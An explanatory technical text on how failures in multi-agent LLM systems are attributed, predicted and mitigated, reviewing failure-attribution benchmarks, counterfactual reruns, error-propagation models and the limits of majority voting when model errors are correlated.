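The judges were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A builder who only needs to decide which agent to improve first could use this result.

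### Attribution from the trace alone

A judge that reads a long trace often blames a visible but harmless mistake. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by building a *dependency graph*, which shows which steps led to which others. A model first lists everything that looks wrong. It then connects an earlier step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient to cause the later one. Finally, the method estimates how much correcting each connected step would improve the final answer.

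In one of the failed runs, the system had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The right answer was a backtick, but the system answered "k". The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's symbols at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and another agent made up a solution from them at step 12. The method attributed the failure to step 12 because it estimated that correcting this step would help most. It made this estimate by having a model predict how the corrected runs would go, without rerunning the agents.

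Across six models, this method identified the right step in 44.8% of the short runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method in the test. It took about five minutes per run, while reading the whole trace in one call took 15 seconds.

A different approach compares failed runs with successful ones. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, which ranks agents as more or less suspicious according to how they appear in the two groups. This ranking wouldn't help the shop much, because all four calls appear in every run, so the shop would have to compare the calls' outputs. Suppose it processes the kettle email 50 times. The first note mentions the recall in 30 runs, and 28 of those end in a refund. None of the other 20 runs end in a refund. This points strongly to the first note but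 doesn't prove that it is the cause. If the notes that mention the recall are also clearer about the date, the comparison can't show which of the two differences affects the outcome.

By late 2026, newer models with a plain prompt did better than older models with the graph method, at least on long runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

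| Method | Source | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Zhang and colleagues | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Zhang and colleagues | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5 with dependency graph | *DCFA* | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only | Zheng and colleagues | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only | Zheng and colleagues | 46% | 39% |

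The last two rows seem to cover about half of the benchmark. Judging by the percentages, they include only 28 Magentic-One runs, so the difference between 36% and 39% is a single run. Claude Opus 5 was the best at naming the agent at fault, and was right in 82% of the Magentic-One runs. But even the best model was wrong about the step in three out of five long runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises builders to keep people involved in attribution.

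The traces in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received, which developers debugging their own system often have. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs, prompts and settings. A method that searched these full traces found the step at fault 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Saving every input is therefore a simple way to make later debugging easier.

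Human labels are expensive, so other researchers insert an error into a run and record where they put it. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures of this kind, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Some methods locate injected errors far more often than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that compares steps by their words and letter sequences, without a language model. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 injected failures, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. The language model Qwen2.5-14B found it in 62% of the injected failures and 24% of the natural ones.

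Injected errors may be easier to find because they stand out from the surrounding text. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found 86.8% of the injected errors. But on agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as always guessing the last step (49.4%).

### Changing a step and running again

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment that a builder can carry out, at least approximately. Researchers did something similar with the captioning program when they put people's corrections into it and reran the later components. Ma and colleagues automated the idea for agents with a method called DoVer, which splits a trace into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, a model proposes a faulty step and writes a better instruction or plan. DoVer then restores the system to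 that point, inserts the edit, and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

A proposal counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit at least twice but make little or no progress, and as partly validated if they make some progress without solving the task. In many cases the agents didn't follow the edited instruction, so the test was inconclusive.

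| Source of the questions | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, sample used in Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

DoVer refuted one proposal, that the browsing agent was at fault for not finding a data file. It told the agent to open the file, but the agent had already done so in the original run, and the new runs failed too. Even an inconclusive test can help a programmer find a missing ability. In one such test, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen. The researchers then added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

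### What a rerun proves

When outputs vary, a successful rerun is weak evidence that an edit helped, because the system might have succeeded on a second try without it. If the system has a 30% chance of success from the chosen point, a useless edit would pass DoVer's test of two successes in three about 22% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a more lenient rule, which holds a step responsible if any of several proposed corrections leads to success. With five useless proposals and the same 30% chance, the step would be held responsible about 83% of the time.

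A fair test also needs reruns from the same point without the edit. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures a similar effect by regenerating one step and recording how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Such tests can require many runs. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 runs with the edit and 40 without, so testing ten suspected steps would take about 800 runs.

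The other definition also changes when outputs vary, because failure is rarely inevitable after any one step. The chance of success might fall from 60% to 40% at one step and to 5% at another. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates these chances by continuing a run from successive points. The estimates depend on the agent and its remaining budget as well as the step, and 31% of the continuations ran out of budget. A stronger model, or the same model with more time, might recover from a point where the tested agent could not.

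Reruns also have to start from the right state, which can be hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this using a fixed policy instead of a language model to choose actions in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved the state at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

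The saved state had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The mismatches never changed the final grade in this test, so comparing grades alone would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how well an unedited rerun matches the original before drawing conclusions from an edited one. Exact matches may be impossible with a hosted model, but a builder can instead compare success rates over many runs.

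In a rerun, the outside world also has to match the corrected history. If the history of the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" is corrected but the account keeps that name, the rerun tests a situation that couldn't have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore distinguish the effect of what an agent reads from the total effect of a mistake, which includes the agent's changes to its surroundings.

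### Is there one right answer?

Low scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect doubtful labels. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, they considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. Nine of these runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, more than one agent was at fault. For instance, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

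In their study of 95 runs, Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of each error, which is a slightly different question. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the origin was earlier than the labelled step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. In 11 runs it was later, mostly because the agents had fixed the labelled mistake and then failed because of another.

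Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct answer about which step was at fault. Whether a step is a mistake can depend on how one thinks the agents should have approached the task. One expert may expect them to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. They disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. The benchmark keeps all their answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them, which gives programmers a sensible order in which to investigate.

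When models produced several answers for each run, their answers and reasons closely matched the experts'. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than weak models, were mainly responsible for the poor results. This is probably too generous to the models, because a method that can give several answers has more chances to match one of several accepted labels. GPT-5 also missed the labelled step in almost half of the cases that Ma and colleagues considered clear.

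A more basic problem is that some labels in Who&When name an agent as the one at fault in runs that the model provider's content filter ended. These crashes, which Wang and colleagues discovered, ended 45% of the Magentic-One runs. For the 25 runs in which the harness printed its own answer, the labels name the orchestrator in 4 cases and another agent, usually the browsing agent, in 21. The browsing agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but the label doesn't show whether correcting it would have prevented the crash. A method can therefore score well on such a run by naming the browsing agent.

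*ReplayRCA* (2026) bases its scores on replaying the run and checking the outcome with a program, instead of on a model's opinion. This makes the test more objective, but the scores still depend on how faithfully the replays reproduce the original run.

### Do models recognise the step without naming it?

A model might also contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for this information in seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a trace, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the activations at the end of each step and trained a *linear probe*, which scores a step by a weighted sum of its activations. They trained it to give the highest score to the step labelled as faulty.

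On the short Who&When runs, the probes found the right step 37–48% of the time, compared with 11–24% for the best prompt for each model. On the Magentic-One runs, the figures were 18–29% for the probes and 4–18% for the prompts. The researchers conclude that the models encode much more information about the failure than their answers contain.

They then tried to get this information into the models' answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use. The researchers found heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and fed those heads' selections into other heads that strongly influenced the answer. With this change, called *grafting*, the models correctly identified the faulty step in 22–38% of the short runs.

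The probes had an advantage over the prompted models because they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. Duan and colleagues trained a word-matching program on such labels, and it found the right step in 37% of the short runs without using a language model. The probes may therefore be partly detecting wording typical of the labelled steps rather than the model's understanding of the failure. Grafting is better evidence that the model has useful information, because it improves the model's own answer, but it also needs labelled runs to find the right heads. Both techniques require access to a model's internals, so builders can't use them on closed models.

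## Can failures be predicted from measurements of the parts?

Engineers can often predict how a conventional system will behave before they build it. If one amplifier doubles a signal and another triples it, an engineer can tell from the wiring diagram that the two in series will multiply it by six. This works because each amplifier behaves the same way in the chain as on the test bench, and because a single number describes its effect on any signal in its working range.

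The *p*ⁿ rule makes the same kind of forecast for LLM components from their success rates, and it can be badly wrong. Researchers have therefore tried measuring how much each component's output changes when its input changes.

### Following an injected error

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run a multi-agent system twice on the same question with the same settings. In one run, they insert an error, such as a wrong date, into the text that one or more agents receive. An LLM judge then compares the two runs at each agent, scoring from 0 to 1 how much the agent's input and output each differ. It gives separate scores for wrong facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance.

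Their method, REPA, describes each agent with two equations:

*x*ᵢₙ = *A f*

*x*ₒᵤₜ = *M x*ᵢₙ

Here *f* lists the changes in the separate texts that the agent reads, *x*ᵢₙ is the change in its whole input, and *x*ₒᵤₜ is the change in its output. *A* and *M* are tables of nonnegative numbers, which the researchers estimate by regression. To forecast a new run, they measure the inserted error and work through the agents in order, using the predicted changes from earlier agents instead of measured ones.

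With two agents and one kind of error, the tables become single numbers. Suppose an error changes the first agent's input by *z* = 0.5. This agent passes on 80% of any change (*m*₁ = 0.8), so its output changes by 0.4. The second agent's input changes by 90% of that (*a* = 0.9), or 0.36, and its output by half as much (*m*₂ = 0.5), or 0.18. If the second agent also reads the altered text directly, with a weight of *b* = 0.4, its input changes by another 0.2 and the final output changes by 0.28. The general formula is:

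final change = *m*₂(*a m*₁ + *b*)*z*

In a larger workflow, REPA multiplies the numbers along each route from the error to the answer and adds up the routes.

Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, on questions that require facts from several documents. They compared REPA with simpler regressions that predict the final change directly from the inserted error. The table gives averages over the three models. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and measured effects come in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

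| Method | Rank correlation | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for the whole system | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| One multiplier for each kind of error | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Direct regression with all kinds of error | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.23 |

REPA was much better at ranking, but its forecasts were only slightly more accurate. Forecasts can rank changes perfectly and still get their sizes wrong. If the true changes are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a perfect rank correlation, although each is off by 0.4. In a further test on ten sets of questions, REPA had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02 on questions about DNA. On photosynthesis, the rank correlation was still 0.82, but the average error was 0.39.

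The comparison also favours REPA because the direct regression used one formula per workflow regardless of where the error entered, while REPA's equations distinguish an error that one agent receives from one in the text that several agents share. Averaged over the workflows, factual errors lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points when they were in the shared text, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent received them. A direct regression that accounted for where the error entered might have ranked the cases much better.

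REPA predicts how far the content shifts rather than how often the task fails. The two can differ because a large shift can be harmless and a small one can make a right answer wrong. Like other fault-injection methods, REPA also can't measure how often errors arise in normal use. The judge that scored these runs received information about the inserted error and an instruction to ignore it, which may have affected the scores.

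A ranking can still be useful for deciding what to repair. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled agents by replacing their instructions, then compared several methods for choosing one agent to restore. One method, related to REPA, selects the agent whose work declined more than the decline in its inputs can explain. Restoring that agent raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

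### Small changes that switch the path

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured similar effects in two commercial pipelines that answer users' questions. They relied mainly on natural variation, running the same request several times and comparing the outputs. For a connection from component *i* to component *j*, they define the sensitivity as:

*σ*ᵢⱼ = average of (change in *j*'s output ÷ change in *i*'s output)

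The measure of change depends on the type of output. For a category, the change is 0 or 1. For a set of documents, it is the share of documents that the two sets don't have in common. For text, it is the distance between numerical representations of the meaning. A connection amplifies changes if *σ* is above 1 and absorbs them if *σ* is below 1.

In one of the pipelines, a rewriter turns the request into search queries, a search finds documents, a planner decides what to do, and a composer writes the reply. The sensitivities along this route are 1.128, 0.295 and 1.069, and their product is 0.356, close to the 0.366 that Nilayam and Nayak measured between the rewriter and the reply. In the other case they checked, the product was also within about 4% of the measured value.

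But the same pipeline has two other routes from the rewriter to the reply, with products of 0.353 and 0.317. Adding up all three would give 1.03, almost three times the measured effect. The total is too high because each sensitivity includes changes that reached component *j* by other routes. REPA also adds up routes, but it avoids this problem by estimating the contributions of an agent's inputs jointly. Nilayam and Nayak recommend a joint regression wherever routes meet again.

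The averages are also unlike most actual runs. On the two connections in this pipeline that amplified changes on average, 52–65% of changes shrank, while 12–23% grew by more than half, some about sevenfold. Changing one word in a search query often has no effect, but sometimes it brings up different documents.

A small change can put a run on a different path, for instance if the planner searches again instead of answering. The *bifurcation threshold* of a component is the smallest change in its output that leads to a different path. The planner's estimated threshold was 0.102, based on ordinary runs. For the rewriter, Nilayam and Nayak deliberately changed the prompt and estimated a threshold of about 0.25, but they had little data on changes below 0.4, so the true threshold may be lower. An estimate based on the smallest such change seen so far can fall but not rise with more runs.

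The thresholds also don't carry over well between situations. In some runs with a changed rewriter prompt, the planner's output changed by only about 0.01, a tenth of its estimated threshold. That small change switched one category, and the run took a different path.

The refund pipeline always runs in the same order, so it has no paths to switch between, but its decision call behaves in much the same way. Deleting the few words about the recall letter from the first note changes a refund to a refusal, while most other edits of that size don't change the decision. A single multiplier therefore describes the decision poorly, though it can describe an amplifier because an amplifier's response is smooth.

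Nilayam and Nayak consider their sensitivities valid only near the conditions in which they measured them, and advise measuring again after a large change to a prompt, model or document index. However, those are the changes whose effects builders would most like to predict.

### Errors as an epidemic

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a system. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. As in a model of an infectious disease, agents can catch the claim from other agents and can also recover. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then:

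*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *β s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. *β* is the chance that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one message passes the claim on.

While few agents hold the claim, their expected number is multiplied by roughly 1 − *δ* + *βρ* each round. The *spectral radius* *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected, and equals *k* if every agent reads *k* others. The claim therefore spreads at first if *βρ* > *δ*. In a group of four agents that all read one another, *ρ* is 3. With *δ* = 0.2, the expected number grows by about 10% per round if *β* is 0.1, and shrinks by about 5% if *β* is 0.05.

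This threshold distinguishes few real systems from one another. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four topologies, *δ* came out between 0 and 0.025, so almost any group of agents that read one another would be above the threshold. In a one-way pipeline, *ρ* is exactly 0 because no message ever returns to an earlier component. The threshold then rules out growth even if every call passes the claim on faithfully and it ends up in the reply. The full equation does allow a claim to spread down a pipeline this way, but its good fit to the data isn't a successful forecast, because Xie and colleagues chose *β* and *δ* to match curves they had already measured.

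The measurements are more informative than the threshold. Xie and colleagues placed an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and tested six popular frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, and a reviewer didn't reliably prevent this. These results probably overstate how easily a chance mistake would spread, because agents are supposed to rely on their instructions.

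How far the claim spread also depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, a claim that started with that agent reached all the agents. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A builder can identify the central agent from the system diagram, without measuring anything.

### Choosing between designs

Rather than follow errors, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict which design would work best. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools and a matched computing budget for every design. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

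- In an *independent* team, agents work separately and their outputs are joined without any comparison.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, agents debate with one another.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

Teams performed anywhere from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse than a single agent. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where centralised teams raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study the news while others studied company filings and operations. The largest loss was on crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, where independent teams lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%. In one example, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the material and crafts the item, which leaves little work to divide among a team.

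Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict success rates. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success on the same benchmark, and measures of coordination such as the extra computation a team needs. On data left out of the fitting, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). A formula with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained about 36% (*R*² = 0.360).

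The measurements of coordination therefore added almost nothing. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues gave each design the same coordination figures on every benchmark, so the formula couldn't account for the possibility that three agents might coordinate well on a financial report and badly on a crafting task.

Choosing a design was easier than predicting its success rate. The formula's top choice was the best design in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. But the held-out cases came from the same benchmarks as the rest of the data. When Kim and colleagues applied the formula to three newer models on web browsing, it ranked hybrid teams first for all three and predicted a 56% success rate. The hybrid teams succeeded 39–44% of the time, while a centralised or decentralised team did best for each model, at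 48–50%.

A simpler forecast requires only a test of a single agent. According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and terminal work. But the formula's term for this effect is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for how similar results are within each of the six benchmarks. Luck may also contribute, because these 16 comparisons used only 20 tasks each, and a single agent that scores well by chance is harder for a team to beat.

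### What an amplification of 17.2 means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by 4.4. The latest version of their study defines these factors as a measure of the extra computation that results from coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the traces. A reader could easily misread the first factor as meaning that independent teams fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes the factors as ratios of error rates but warns against reading them literally.

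They can't be ratios of failure probability. Suppose that each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p*, and that the team fails only if at least one agent makes an error. By the *union bound*, the team fails with probability at most *np*, however the errors overlap, so it is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. In an example from Banu, three agents each make an error 10% of the time, independently, so the team fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. The independent teams in the study had three agents, so their limit is 3.

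An agent in a team might do worse than the same agent alone, for example because it gets a smaller share of the budget, and the limit of 3 would then not apply. But the single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, and no team can fail more than 100% of the time. The ratio of the average failure rates therefore can't exceed 1.87. The average success rates show how small it really is:

| Design | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
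|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Decentralised teams had a trace-level factor of 7.8 and failed slightly less often than single agents. The factor had no significant effect of its own in the formula for success rates.

### Passing on uncertainty

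Alternatively, each component could output an estimate of its uncertainty, and the system could combine the estimates. Laboratories routinely combine measurement uncertainties this way. If two lengths have independent standard errors of 3 mm and 4 mm, their sum has a standard error of 5 mm.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to carry information about uncertainty through LLM systems. It distinguishes between carrying this information within a single request to a model, between components, and from the system to people. This is difficult because the information can change its meaning along the way. In the paper's example, an employee asks whether the travel budget policy allows a laptop purchase for a contractor. The search finds rules for employees but little about contractors. The system can record this gap and search again, or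 let the model draft an answer. The model's confidence in its draft may then determine whether a person reviews the answer or the employee sees a warning.

Confidence that an answer follows from the retrieved rules is different from confidence that those are the right rules. Likewise, the refund pipeline's decision call could be 99% confident in refusing the kettle refund, reasonably so if the note it received omits the recall letter. Combining such figures from all four calls would give a high predicted chance of success for a wrong reply. Xia and colleagues list a formal theory of how uncertainty combines across components as an open challenge.

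### From a ranking to a failure rate

To forecast how often the refund pipeline fails, the shop would need two numbers for each call: the share of live runs in which the call introduces an error (*e*), and the share of those errors that spoil the reply (*h*). If two errors rarely occur in the same run, then:

failure rate ≈ *e*₁*h*₁ + *e*₂*h*₂ + *e*₃*h*₃ + *e*₄*h*₄

Suppose the extraction call omits a needed fact in 2% of runs, and 60% of these omissions lead to a wrong reply. The extraction call then causes failures in 1.2% of runs. The call that writes the email makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of runs, and all of these mistakes reach the customer. Ranking the calls by the effect of a single error would put the email-writing call first, although the extraction call causes more than twice as many failures.

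REPA and QUIVER provide information related to *h*, but they measure changes in content rather than wrong replies. Neither measures *e*. The shop could estimate *h* by injecting errors and grading the final replies. To estimate *e*, it would have to grade each call's work on live emails.

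## Do votes and checkers make the whole more reliable than its parts?

Engineers have long made reliable machines from unreliable parts by installing spares. A common arrangement has three parts do the same job and uses the majority's answer. Suppose the shop runs its decision call three times on every note, and each call is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two calls are wrong, which has a probability of

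3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three calls err independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Suppose instead that the calls share half of their errors, so that all three get the same 5% of requests wrong. On the other requests, each call errs independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time. Extra voters can remove the 0.8% that comes from independent errors coinciding, but not the shared 5%.

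| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

The kettle refusal is a shared error. If the note leaves out the recall letter, every decision call that reads the note will probably refuse, and a unanimous refusal looks more trustworthy than a single one.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

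In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The hope is that separately written programs will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

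Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as often as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless.

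Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a builder who needs extreme reliability can't confirm it by testing. If three programs fail independently, each once in 10,000 runs, two of them will fail together about once in 33 million runs. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate would take 100 million runs without a joint failure.

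Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, these programs had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected. Even among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle around them.

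Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on an average of 131 across all 17,296 possible trios. If the programs had failed independently, the average for trios would have been below one. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The trios that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, which suggests that nearly all of them had two members with the same fault.

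### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

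Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where accurate models agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. If the rest is real, replacing every voter with a more accurate model also makes the voters' remaining errors more alike.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the wrong models tended to agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a related problem with 17 models that answer questions about images. Five belonged to one family, and when they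 made the same mistake, they could outvote the best model even if it was right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out a limit on every method that selects one of the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on a share *β* of questions, no such method can be right more than 1 − *β* of the time. For 67 models on competition mathematics, *β* was 5.2%, though this rests on only 17 questions. On 79 graduate-level science questions, *β* was practically zero with multiple-choice answers and 12.7% when the models had to write their own. When there are few options, some model in a large group will usually pick the right one, so multiple-choice tests can make a group look more reliable than it is.

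Comparing models two at a time doesn't reveal *β*. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair has two wrong answers on the same questions. If those two questions are the same for every pair, all three models fail on them, and the majority is wrong on two. If they are different for each pair, the three models never all fail on the same question, but the majority is wrong on six.

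Most votes in Chen's experiments stayed far below the limit. In all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored lower than the group's best member, by an average of 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But among models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, a result Chen considers tentative.

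Repeated calls to one model have more errors in common. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of votes:

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of attempts and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *ρ* = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above 3.3. Efforts to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't help on competition mathematics. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for votes among different models. Under its assumptions, if each model errs 10% of the time and the hidden variables behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of models would still be wrong 3.5% of the time.

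### Why more calls can lower accuracy

A vote picks the most common answer, which isn't always the right one. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) call a question easy if a model gives the right answer more often than any other, and hard if some wrong answer is more common. In their fact-checking example, GPT-3.5 chose the right verdict on an easy claim 67% of the time, so adding votes made that verdict nearly certain to win. On a hard claim, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong verdict nearly certain to win.

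When a set contains both kinds of question, accuracy can rise at first and then fall as votes are added. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a call is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One call is right 62.5% of the time overall. A vote of three is right 64.6% of the time, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. With 21 votes, accuracy on the easy questions can barely rise any further, and overall accuracy is down to 58.7%. With more votes it falls toward 50%, as the vote gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

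Chen and colleagues found this rise and fall on the fact-checking claims as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. They also found it when the model first discarded answers it judged wrong. Their model is old, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose most common answer to some questions is wrong. They could also predict the best number of calls from a small sample, so a builder doesn't have to try every number.

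Suppose the refund pipeline's extraction call mentions the recall in 60% of its notes, and the shop generates 21 notes and follows the majority. The majority would mention the recall 83% of the time. If a small change to the prompt lowered the 60% to 40%, the majority would omit the recall 83% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from a task where the right answer was the most common one at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would have almost no chance of finishing without voting.

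Each call made a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt. The calls used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

For each move, the system kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* with probability

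*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

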